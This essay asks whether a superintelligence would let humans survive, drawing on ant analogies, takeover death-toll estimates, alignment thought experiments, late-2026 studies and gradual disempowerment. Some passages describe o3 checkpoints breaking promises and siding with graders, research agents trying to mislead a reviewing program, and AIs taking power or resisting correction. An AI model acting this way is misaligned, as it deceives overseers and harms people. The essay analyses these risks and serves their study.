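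The human limit would still leave a superintelligence 1,900 terawatts, 100 times today's energy use. If it turned 1 percent of that into kinetic energy, it could launch about 300 tonnes of equipment out of Earth's gravity every second. An AI that cared a little about people could stay within the limit on Earth for a while and expand elsewhere. Zhu and Zhu recommend moving computers off the planet to keep their heat away from living things, though they warn that the rocket launches would also add heat.

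### Why the early years matter most

Even if machines eventually preferred space, as Stock expects, they would have to start with Earth's resources. These would be nearly everything a new superintelligence had, and would become a tiny share of its total only after it had built an industry in space.

The main disadvantage to an AI of sparing people might therefore be delay. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, and Greenblatt expects less than a month. A month would be negligible for an AI with billions of years ahead of it, since it is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years.

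The same month's delay could put an AI with rivals at a serious disadvantage. Suppose two AIs each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect people. Its industry is then half the size of the other's, and stays that way for as long as both keep growing at that rate. If they went to war, the AI that paused could lose everything because of it. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after AI takes over.

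Several competing superintelligences might therefore be more dangerous for people than one, even if they all cared slightly about people. They could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, as countries sometimes agree to limit fishing, but each would have to trust the others to comply or be able to check that they did.

An impatient AI would be dangerous even without rivals. If it cared mostly about the next few years, a month's delay would mean losing a large part of what it wanted. Greenblatt points out, though, that an impatient AI would also have less reason to spend years taking over the world and more reason to accept a deal.

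### Why people poison ants indoors

Few people bother to destroy an ant nest at the end of the garden, because it does them almost no harm. When ants of the same species get into the kitchen sugar, they are a nuisance, and people put out a few dollars' worth of bait to get rid of them.

If $5 of bait killed 10,000 ants, poisoning all 20 quadrillion ants in the world would cost $10 trillion, even if every ant were as easy to reach as the ones in the kitchen. Killing them all would also damage soils and kill the many plants and animals that depend on ants. People leave most ants alone because exterminating them would cost more than tolerating them, and poison the ones indoors because killing those costs less.

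The same comparison can be written for a superintelligence. Let *C* be everything it would lose by leaving people alone, *R* the cost of removing them, and *V* the value it places on their survival, all in the same units. It leaves people alone if:

*C* < *R* + *V*

Garden ants survive even though hardly anyone values them, because their *C* is close to zero. *R* would probably protect humans less and less, because a more capable AI could remove them more easily. Humans would then have to rely on a low *C* or a high *V*.

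People would also be more like ants in a kitchen than ants in a garden, because they live where machines could most easily start building.

#### The cost of keeping watch

The risk that people would build a rival superintelligence adds to *C*. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us* that taking people apart would be easier than watching them well enough to stop them from building one, especially as they would try to evade surveillance.

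One reader replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human and still use far less than a trillionth of its eventual resources. Christiano agrees that the threat from humans would be negligible for a very powerful AI, but he thinks a weaker one might kill large numbers of people because it had no safer way to win.

This seems right, and it makes the early years even more dangerous. Until an AI controlled the chip factories, it would be watching billions of people with its small resources on Earth, and it could not yet safely let any of them build a rival.

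Greenblatt observes that human coups often involve surprisingly little killing, partly because bloodshed provokes resistance. His critics answer that coup leaders need a population to govern, whereas an AI would not. But an AI gaining power gradually might still do better by not frightening anyone.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt has tried to put numbers on all this. He assumes that AIs whose goals seriously conflict with their developers' intentions have already seized effectively all power. On that assumption, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and gives a 25 percent chance of human extinction. He divides the danger into three causes:

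| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI industry | 25 percent chance that a large share of people die | 15 percent |
| The takeover itself | About 25 percent of people on average, if industry doesn't kill everyone | 5 percent |
| AIs that want to kill people or do something equally bad to them | 8 percent chance of many deaths | 4 percent |

The first row depends on slight concern. Greenblatt thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a faint motive to keep people alive. That motive might come from their own preferences or from hope of a reward from others who cared about humans, such as aliens they met later. He gives a 20 percent chance that a faint motive would fail because of impatience, competition, or neglect. People and organisations hardly ever act on their smallest priorities, and AIs might not either. This leaves about a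 70 percent chance that slight concern exists and is enough to keep people alive, which he raises to 75 percent to allow for AIs that care more than slightly or don't want to expand quickly.

Even then, people might not keep the Earth. An AI with very little concern for them could let the oceans boil and put people in a shelter, where they would survive but be displaced. Or it could keep only scans of their brains, which Greenblatt estimates might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources, perhaps a thousandth of what preserving the planet would take.

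These numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt has changed them several times. In an early comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50 percent chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99 percent of people, and later cut this to about 20 percent. Since publishing the estimates in the table, he has become more pessimistic again and now puts the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity at perhaps 35 percent.

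Another critic expects a takeover to kill about 89 percent of people on average, and doubts that the toll would be close to half. When a plane crash kills anyone, the critic says, it kills everyone on board about half the time and only rarely kills an intermediate share. People who saw the oceans heating up would also fight back, so an AI that had been willing to let billions die would probably kill the rest. This is persuasive only if people could still put up a serious fight at that stage.

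### What would decide it

The share of sunlight that reaches Earth matters less than three things that no one can measure yet. The first is how much a superintelligence would care about people, and whether it would give up a share of its wealth to keep them alive or would always rather gain another galaxy. The second is how quickly it could expand into space, since that determines how long it would depend on the land and energy that people need. The third is how much of a threat it would consider people to be.

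How much a superintelligence would have to care about humans to leave them alone depends heavily on its resources and the threats it faces. Once it had an industry in space and no reason to fear people, a willingness to devote a billionth of its resources to them could be enough. While it was still confined to Earth, racing a rival and worried about what people might build next, it might have to risk much of what it had. Greenblatt gives about a 30 percent chance that AIs which had taken over would value human survival at more than a thousandth of their resources, and even a thousandth might be far too little while they were still confined to Earth.

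## Whether humans, unlike ants, can shape the minds that surpass them

Ants had no say in how much humans would care about them. They could not test early humans and keep only the ones who avoided harming ants. Humans are in a much better position with AI, because people design AI systems, choose what to train them on and decide which versions to release. A developer can test a new model in thousands of invented situations before the public uses it, retrain it if it behaves badly, and discard it if retraining fails.

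The largest difference between the two cases is that humans, unlike ants, would have a chance to shape the minds that surpass them. This could change the outcome, because a superintelligence made to care about people even slightly might leave them alone.

But making something doesn't guarantee that it will want what you want. Evolution shaped humans by favouring those who left the most descendants, yet humans invented contraception. Training has a similar weakness, because it strengthens behaviour that scores well, and very different aims can produce the same behaviour. The makers might also want the wrong thing, such as an advantage over a rival company. And the makers might lose their influence early if AI systems took over designing their own successors.

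Even makers with good intentions and full control would need to know what to ask for. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, thinks this would be very hard if a superintelligence were as far beyond people as people are beyond ants.

### Seven ways to align humans with ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer supposes that ants had been able to align humans with their interests. Aligned humans, in his sense, do what the ants want as the ants themselves understand it, which may differ from what humans think is good for ants. He assumes that the technical side works and that nobody upgrades the ants' brains. He then uses seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants to explore what success would look like.

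In the first, the humans build bridges for their colony and spear anteaters without much thought for their own safety. They do both jobs well. When a disease starts killing the ants, the humans don't know what to do, because their work has never involved studying how the world works.

The humans in the second memoir have more freedom and a goal of their own, the satisfaction of killing an anteater close to a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, then drop each anteater beside a colony and spear it. Sometimes the anteater eats a lot of ants first, which genuinely saddens the humans. The ants would be better off without humans. Conitzer points out that in stories about an AI that turns everything into paperclips, the mistake is obvious in hindsight. The ants, however, could never have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

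One way to prevent such surprises is to let the humans think freely but act only in familiar ways. In the third memoir, they study disease in their spare time and identify the fungus that is killing the ants, but they keep building bridges and fighting predators. As the colonies collapse, they need fewer bridges, so the humans have more time for research. Conitzer thinks training an AI to copy demonstrations could have this result.

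In the fourth memoir, the humans can only give information, like a proposed kind of AI that answers questions and does nothing else. They tell the ants where food and predators are, although an ant that knows about a predator can't always escape it. They can't explain infectious disease, so the fungus spreads.

The humans in the fifth memoir can act on what they learn, provided the ants would recognise the action. They lead infected ants away from the nest and keep others from following. They are not allowed to develop an antifungal drug, because it is too far beyond anything an ant could understand, and many colonies collapse.

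The ants do survive in the sixth memoir. They have made the Ant Hill sacred, and humans may do anything except change it. Humans fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. But the ants can never leave Earth, even if they would have liked to, because living elsewhere would change the Ant Hill. Conitzer also questions whether a universe full of intelligent beings should exist only to protect one species on one planet.

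In the last memoir, by a spaceship engineer, humans have given up asking the ants about things they can't understand, and a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they knew what humans know. After some controversy, it has decided that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts there is a right answer, since an ant that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. The Council could simply maximise the ants' pleasure, but that would reflect its own view of what is good for them.

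Judged only by whether the ants survive, most of these arrangements aren't so bad. The fungus would presumably have killed the ants even without humans, and in several of the memoirs the humans help the ants in other ways. Only the anteater farms clearly leave the ants worse off than they would be without humans. Conitzer allows that people might settle for a kind of alignment that wastes many opportunities, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

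Humans may also be better than ants at stating what they want. A patient who knows nothing about drugs can ask a doctor to cure an infection, and can tell when the fever has gone. People could likewise ask a superintelligence for a result and leave the method to it, whereas the ants who lost their colonies to the fungus had restricted how humans could help. But the doctor also knows, without being told, that the patient doesn't want a cure that leaves her in a coma. The anteater farms show how badly pursuing a goal can turn out when the two sides don't share such assumptions.

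### Leaving the decision to the machine

If people can't describe what they want well enough, they could ask a superintelligence to do whatever is right. Conitzer thinks whether this is wise depends on *moral realism*, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone believes. If moral realism is true, a superintelligence would probably be better than people at discovering moral facts, and people might feel more comfortable letting it decide. If it is false, the superintelligence would have no such facts to discover, and mistakes in its instructions would be harder to avoid.

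Moral realism would not be enough to make people safe. A machine might know what was right and not care, as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows. Or it might care, and people might dislike what morality required. Conitzer asks whether we would accept it if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard.

Conitzer suggests that the problem of aligning superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that nobody could solve it well without also solving the other problems of philosophy. He adapts the term from "NP-complete" in computer science. A fast method for any NP-complete problem, such as one version of the problem of planning delivery routes, would give a fast method for thousands of others. Nobody has found one, but delivery companies still plan their routes reasonably well. Conitzer hopes that people could likewise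 find a good enough way to align superintelligence, perhaps with help from less advanced AI, or after a long period of reflection if they can avoid a race.

### How wide would the gap be?

Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on alignment are really imagining an AI much closer to us than we are to ants. He describes five possibilities:

- *A small lead.* AI might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its reasons with enough effort. Conitzer doubts that human intelligence is so close to the limit, given how recently humans appeared.
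- *Special abilities.* An AI might be far better than people at engineering, for example, but worse in other ways. It could still release an organism that killed everyone, even if it couldn't keep itself running for more than a year afterwards.
- *Shallow imitation.* An AI might copy people well enough to be powerful while understanding very little, and do great damage through its speed and scale.
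- *A builder of something stronger.* An AI that was not superintelligent might be able to make one that was, so people would need to make sure it didn't do so carelessly.
- *No experience of being human.* An AI might be far cleverer than people and still not know what anything feels like to them, so they would have to find a way to supply that knowledge.

He finds the second possibility more realistic than the first. Today's alignment methods might help in all these cases, but he thinks the methods researchers can most easily test now are the least likely to work on a true superintelligence.

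#### No ladder of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer and the founding executive editor of Wired, goes further and denies that such a gap could be measured on one scale. In a 2017 essay for the online magazine Backchannel, he asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla. He says nobody can, because intelligence consists of many different abilities. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other kinds of thinking.

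He expects AI to produce hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than ours at some things and worse at others. Engineers always face trade-offs, so a machine that did everything would do each thing less well than a specialist. He also asks why people assume the limit of intelligence is far above ours, when it could be close. He concedes that he may be wrong, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI above zero but very low.

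Kelly is probably right that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, but a weaker creature can still be in danger. Ants can follow scent trails that people can't detect, but this doesn't protect them from a bulldozer. The danger also doesn't depend on one machine doing everything. Kelly observes that machines as a group can beat a person at any physical task, although no single machine can beat an average person at all of them. Horses lost their work this way, with trucks, tractors and cars each taking part of it.

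His point about experiments is stronger. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that progress requires only more intelligence. A superintelligence couldn't cure cancer by reading every paper, because it would need new data, and cells take days or years to respond to a treatment. Building mines and power stations would also take time. If he is right, people would have longer to notice that an AI had the wrong goals and to correct it, unless it was hiding them.

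#### Fences for a Tyrannosaurus

Newport objects that Yudkowsky never explains how anyone will build a superintelligence. He compares the argument to lecturing a bioethics conference on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. He says a group of writers spent years asking what would happen *if* someone built a superintelligence, and after the release of ChatGPT began asking what would happen *when* someone did. When pressed, he says, nearly all of them answer that an AI slightly smarter than people would build a smarter one, and so on, but this doesn't explain how to build the first.

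A reader who works on AI safety, and who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence, replied that the dinosaur comparison leaves out what is happening now. If tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, most of them expected someone to succeed eventually, and some of the field's founders warned that it could kill everyone, a talk on fences would be sensible. The reader considers even odds of superintelligence within 20 years a reasonable guess. Another reader was more skeptical of such forecasts, noting that people have long predicted fusion reactors in 15 years.

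Newport's comparison suggests a reason to start early, because a fence is much less useful once the animal is loose. Humans' one great advantage over ants is that they can act before the stronger mind exists.

### What AI could and couldn't do in late 2026

Judging by recent results, "small lead" looks too modest, at least in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 major results. The next day, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that almost no human yet understood any of the proofs. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that computers can't quickly find even good approximate answers to many practical problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the paper was impossible to read without help from AI, and that it relied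 on a strange construction unlike the ones experts knew.

In November an AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis in 2009. Aaronson explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the result rules out certain enormous quantum speedups on yes-or-no questions about random data. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson doesn't fully understand the proof but considers it correct. Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, had verified it. Physical Superintelligence, the start-up that found the proof using early access to an Anthropic model, had also shown it to leading researchers, who could explain the result.

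More results followed within weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved on the same day that the permanent, a central quantity in algebra, is much harder to compute than the closely related determinant. Aaronson describes this question in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) as one long regarded as a warm-up for P versus NP. OpenAI then settled how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers must grow with their size. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he had never expected a proof of this kind to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

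This is still very different from the gap between people and ants. An expert who can't follow a proof can ask an AI to explain it, as Moshkovitz did when she had one of OpenAI's models reconstruct the main claims of a confusing passage. The ants in Conitzer's memoirs could learn where a predator was, but they could never have understood a fungus, even if a human had explained it to them.

Lean also lets people trust a proof before anybody understands it. This would be very useful for controlling a superintelligence, but only if people could state what they wanted as precisely as a theorem. Nobody has formally defined what makes a plan good for humanity, so a program like Lean has nothing to check such a plan against.

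#### Mugs without steam

The same models make mistakes on questions that most people would find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to answer a question and its close variants correctly every time. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The questions make AI look somewhat worse than it is, because Kelly and colleagues built them from ones that at least one model had already got wrong.

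Some visual tests show a much larger gap. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 problems that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as counting its separate regions. Three people averaged 96.1 percent, and the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6 percent. But in November, *FlowBench* (2026) found that the newer GPT-6 Astra was better than people at some judgments about distance, getting 85.6 percent correct to their 71.3 percent. The people and the models answered different sets of questions, so this comparison is approximate.

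AI models also differ in what they see well. *HumanSightBench* (2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities but behind another model in recognising colours. Kevin Kelly's view that minds can't be ranked on a single scale therefore describes today's AI fairly well. His prediction that AI wouldn't greatly surpass us looks much weaker, since a system that miscounts mugs can also prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

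Today's AI is closest to Conitzer's second possibility, in which an AI is far ahead of people in some ways and behind in others. Poor vision probably makes it harder for AI to run mines and factories without people. This weakness could also mislead people about how soon they need to solve alignment, because someone who sees an AI miscount mugs may not realise how far ahead of people it already is at something more dangerous.

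### What training teaches

Even if developers know what to ask of an AI, they still have to give it that goal. Companies often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a grader, usually an automatic program, scores the results. A model could score well because it has the goals its developers intended, or because its goal is to get high scores from the grader. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell which by watching what the model does.

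*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, including news articles and company memos. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and others learned the opposite. Telling a model this in its instructions might not have worked, because the model could have disbelieved the claim or recognised a test.

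The researchers next gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool. It couldn't finish the task without breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Late in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

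The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn a good score. A test in which models could falsify reports gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. Their preferences changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

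In one example, a user asked a late version of the model for an odd number. The model could see information about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it disregarded the request in order to score well with the grader. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

All of these results come from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways, and a more capable model might notice that somebody had tampered with its beliefs. The experiment doesn't show what a superintelligence would want.

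It does show that training can produce good behaviour without producing good aims. A model that is honest because it expects a grader to reward honesty may be safe while people can check its work. If it stopped needing their approval, or could take control of the grading, it might have no reason to stay honest. People would be relying on their power over the AI, which they would be most likely to lose if it were superintelligent.

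### AI that repairs AI

Developers can also have AI look for ways to fix such problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten known faults, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked together. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

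For all ten faults, the agents' best method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher was paid $150 an hour.

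Chen and colleagues then had an AI help align a slightly more capable one, which is closer to what people would need for a superintelligence. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its safety training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Newport wrote that nobody knew how to make AI systems that could build cutting-edge systems on their own. This experiment doesn't go that far, but an AI did a substantial part of the work to prepare a stronger successor.

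If each generation of AI could align a slightly stronger one, people might reach superintelligence without having to align something far beyond them in a single step. Success would depend on whether mistakes shrank or grew along the way. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from confirmed cheating, though they warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

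The agents also had a test for every fault they fixed. They would have had nothing to work with if a fault was too new or rare for anyone to have built a test. Faults that only appear after an AI has been working alone for days would take much longer to study, so repairs might fall behind the growth in AI's abilities. The researchers didn't check whether the repairs would last through extensive further reinforcement learning, the kind of training that made o3 more attentive to its grader. A model whose only goal was to please graders might also do well on many of these tests for the wrong reason.

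*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that the approach could fail even if no AI cheats. Much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check, so AI agents could produce a convincing but mistaken case that the next system was safe. If neither they nor the people reading it noticed the error, everyone would go ahead with confidence. Conitzer makes the related point that a less advanced AI, if asked for help, would probably understand how the world looks to a superintelligence no better than we do.

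Humans can influence today's AI systems much more than ants could ever have influenced people. They can remove many faults they know about and can measure. Nobody has shown that humans can give an AI a lasting concern for people that persists when it isn't being watched, and with a superintelligence they might have only one chance to get it right.

### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that people shouldn't expect to keep a superintelligence submissive, because it would find ways around their control. Shear reaches a similar conclusion in his case for organic alignment. Hinton prefers the comparison with a mother and her baby, which he said was the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He therefore wants developers to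 give AI something like maternal instincts, so that it keeps caring about people after it surpasses them.

This comparison suggests a way out of the predicaments in several of Conitzer's memoirs. A baby can't understand infectious disease any better than an ant can, but its mother has it vaccinated anyway, without needing its instructions and despite its protests. The baby therefore lacks the kind of control people usually want. It can get fed by crying, but it has no say in where the family lives. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and ability to make their own choices.

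Babies also grow up, and a good mother gradually lets her child make more decisions, whereas humans might always remain babies beside a superintelligence. Every mother was once a baby herself and has a body much like her child's, which helps her guess what it needs. An AI would have neither advantage, although it would have read almost everything people have written about themselves.

A more serious difficulty is that the maternal instinct evolved because mammals that cared for their young left more descendants. An AI's success has no such link to human survival unless people create one by choosing which AIs to copy. If they tried to do so with rewards, they might get an AI that acted like a mother only when it thought it was being graded. Hinton has said that he doesn't know how to build an AI with a real maternal instinct, but he thinks researchers should be working on it.

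Even real maternal care has limits. A hamster under stress may eat some of her pups, and many birds let the weakest chick starve when food is short. Mothers also care much more about their own young than anyone else's. An AI with a mother's devotion to the customers of one company, or the citizens of one country, could be very dangerous to everybody else.

Hinton's strongest point is that a mother wouldn't want to lose her concern for her baby, even if a pill would let her sleep through its crying. Omohundro and Bostrom argue more generally that an agent with almost any goal would try to keep it. If so, a superintelligence that cared about people would protect that concern as it rewrote itself. But one that cared about something slightly different would protect that just as carefully, so its makers would have to get the maternal instinct right before it could resist correction.

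## Whether survival would be enough

Suppose humans survive beside a superintelligence, as ants have survived beside humans. Ants lose little by having no say in how people run the planet, since they never had one and don't know there is anything to decide. Humans would lose more, because they currently decide what happens to most of the Earth's land and make plans for grandchildren who haven't been born yet.

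Knowing that humans had survived also wouldn't tell you how well they lived, whether they had any influence over the future, or whether anyone needed them. Humanity survives in each of these four imagined futures:

| Future | Welfare | Influence over the future | Needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People own obedient AIs and live on the profits | Good | Strong | No |
| A superintelligence runs the world and gives everyone a comfortable retirement | Good | None | No |
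| A superintelligence keeps people as miners and technicians | Probably poor | None | Yes |
| A superintelligence ignores people, who farm the land it doesn't want | Poor | Only over their own villages | No |

The comfortable retirement is the hardest outcome to judge. In an October 2026 New York Times column, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a similar bargain, in which they could press a button that makes China by far the strongest country in the world, so advanced that Americans can barely follow developments in science or the economy. In return they would get new medicines, cheap energy and more wealth than ever before, but they could never regain control. Klein thinks many people in the AI industry are hoping for a more extreme version of this, with AI in China's place. Anyone who would refuse the offer from China needs a reason to accept it from a machine. One reason is that the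 machine might be kinder than any government, but people would have no remedy if they had misjudged it.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) separates three ways people could lose power to AI. *Incapacitation* means losing the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friends. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. The retired people in the table are disenfranchised but not incapacitated. *Domination* means AI has illegitimate power over people. Bales adds "illegitimate" because power over someone can be harmless, as when a basketball team agrees to let its coach decide who plays where. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting such AI speculative.

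Ordinary voters have some influence to lose, even though it works slowly. A majority can't quickly close a data centre they dislike, but they can replace the government, and if that fails they can try again in a few years. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The second condition matters even to someone who cares only about welfare, because people who can't change anything stay comfortable only if their arrangement never goes wrong.

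### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could slowly lose influence as AI takes over the work, decisions and culture that once required them, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people to function, and AI could remove that need.

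Companies have to pay workers, who spend their wages on things people want. If AI did the work, wages could collapse, and companies might increasingly make chips and power stations for one another. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss from an absolute one. Suppose the world's output grew a hundredfold while people's total income only doubled. They would be twice as rich, but their share of all income would fall from nearly 100 percent to 2 percent. The loss would become absolute if whoever controlled the other 98 percent bid up the price of land until people couldn't afford food.

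Governments have also needed people. Dean Ball, who leads a team at OpenAI that studies AI's long-term effects on society, writes in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026) that political power has always rested on soldiers, police and officials willing to obey and taxpayers willing to pay. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Robots might have obeyed the order. If data centres also supplied the government's revenue, its rulers would have little reason to bargain with the public.

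Countries that live on oil money give some idea of what life might be like once AI takes over most of the work. Many of their governments are less accountable to their citizens than governments that rely on taxes. Norway is the best-known exception, and it was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969. That is mildly encouraging for countries that have strong institutions before then.

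The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas that badly harm the people who hold them have tended to die out, because those people had fewer children or did worse than their neighbours. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and now have only a handful. If AI systems wrote most of the songs, news and arguments, an idea could keep spreading even if it badly harmed the people who held it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of influence would begin with culture, because culture shapes the values people use to govern the economy and the state. It claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence for that is mixed. During the 2020 American election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, and their political attitudes barely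 changed in three months.

Each of these losses could make the others worse. Companies that grew rich through automation could pay for lobbying and advertising. Voters who spent their days with AI companions might come to see restrictions on AI as backward, and a government that depended on AI for its revenue would hesitate to regulate it. Today a country can often correct a failure in one area through another, as when voters demand laws against a monopoly. That would be much harder if people were losing influence over all three at once.

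Kulveit and colleagues think that making each AI system do what its designers intend wouldn't be enough to prevent this. A company's AI could serve the company perfectly while the company stopped serving people. They also think the process could end in extinction, because people need a lot of land and energy and might eventually be unable to stop others from taking them.

### Would people let it happen?

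People own the machines, so it isn't obvious why losing their wages would leave them powerless. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes published online, points out that if AIs earned nothing, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AIs earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. Very unequal ownership might concentrate power among a few people, but humans would still hold it.

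Defenders of the argument answer that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry, and everyone would be in the pensioner's position. They also doubt that people who hold power on paper would keep it in practice. Medieval kings could spend the customs duties collected by the predecessors of Britain's tax office. The office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king today has almost no say in how the money is spent.

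One objection to this comparison is that British kings suffered their largest losses of power in open conflict. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Some later losses were peaceful, though. No monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708, although no law took away the power to refuse. A right can apparently lapse because using it becomes unthinkable, and people's right to overrule AI might lapse in the same way. But fear of another revolution probably helped make kings so restrained.

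Another question in the notes is how the process could disempower the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies. With honest AI advisers, they would see the danger coming, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. Defenders reply that leaders might disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, and that some might accept a deal that left them rich and powerful for a century and let AI take over afterwards, which would put pressure on their rivals to do the same. If the AI advisers really are honest, the critics probably have the stronger argument. But everyone else would take little comfort from a few dozen people keeping control. Ball considers such a concentration of power the most serious long-run danger from AI.

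Another objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good for people. Humans are often selfish and incompetent, and on this view letting them make big decisions is like letting a ten-year-old make them. A well-aligned AI might get people more of what they want than they could get for themselves. This is a good reason to take an AI's advice but a weaker reason to give up the power to reject it, because people should be able to replace a bad adviser, and a ten-year-old eventually grows up and takes over the decisions.

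In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these forecasts show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. They include many feedbacks that make the problem worse and none that slow it down. But people react to what they expect. If customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and even a sound bank may then fail. Fear of AI could likewise produce protests, bans and new political parties long before any superintelligence existed. Jedlička thinks the most important disruptions may come from this upheaval as well as from the technology itself.

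He is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but opposition can fail or come too late. People would do best to object while employers and armies still need them.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an influential 2025 essay, predicts that people and organisations will stay in control and that more and more human jobs will consist of supervising AI. It predicts that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. The essay came out before AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, so its timetable may be too slow. It also sets superintelligence aside as an incoherent idea, so it doesn't address what would happen if someone built one.

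### What people ask of chatbots

The best evidence so far comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's Claude, using software that sorts chats without showing them to researchers. The study looked for conversations that might lead users to believe false things, let the AI make moral judgments for them, or act against their own values. Two of the researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

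Losing a skill didn't count as disempowerment by itself. Sailors who use satellite navigation may forget how to steer by the stars, but they still go where they want. The worrying cases were more personal. Some users asked an AI what to say to a romantic partner, sent its words almost unchanged, and came back for the next message. The AI also told them how many hours to wait before replying. Some later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

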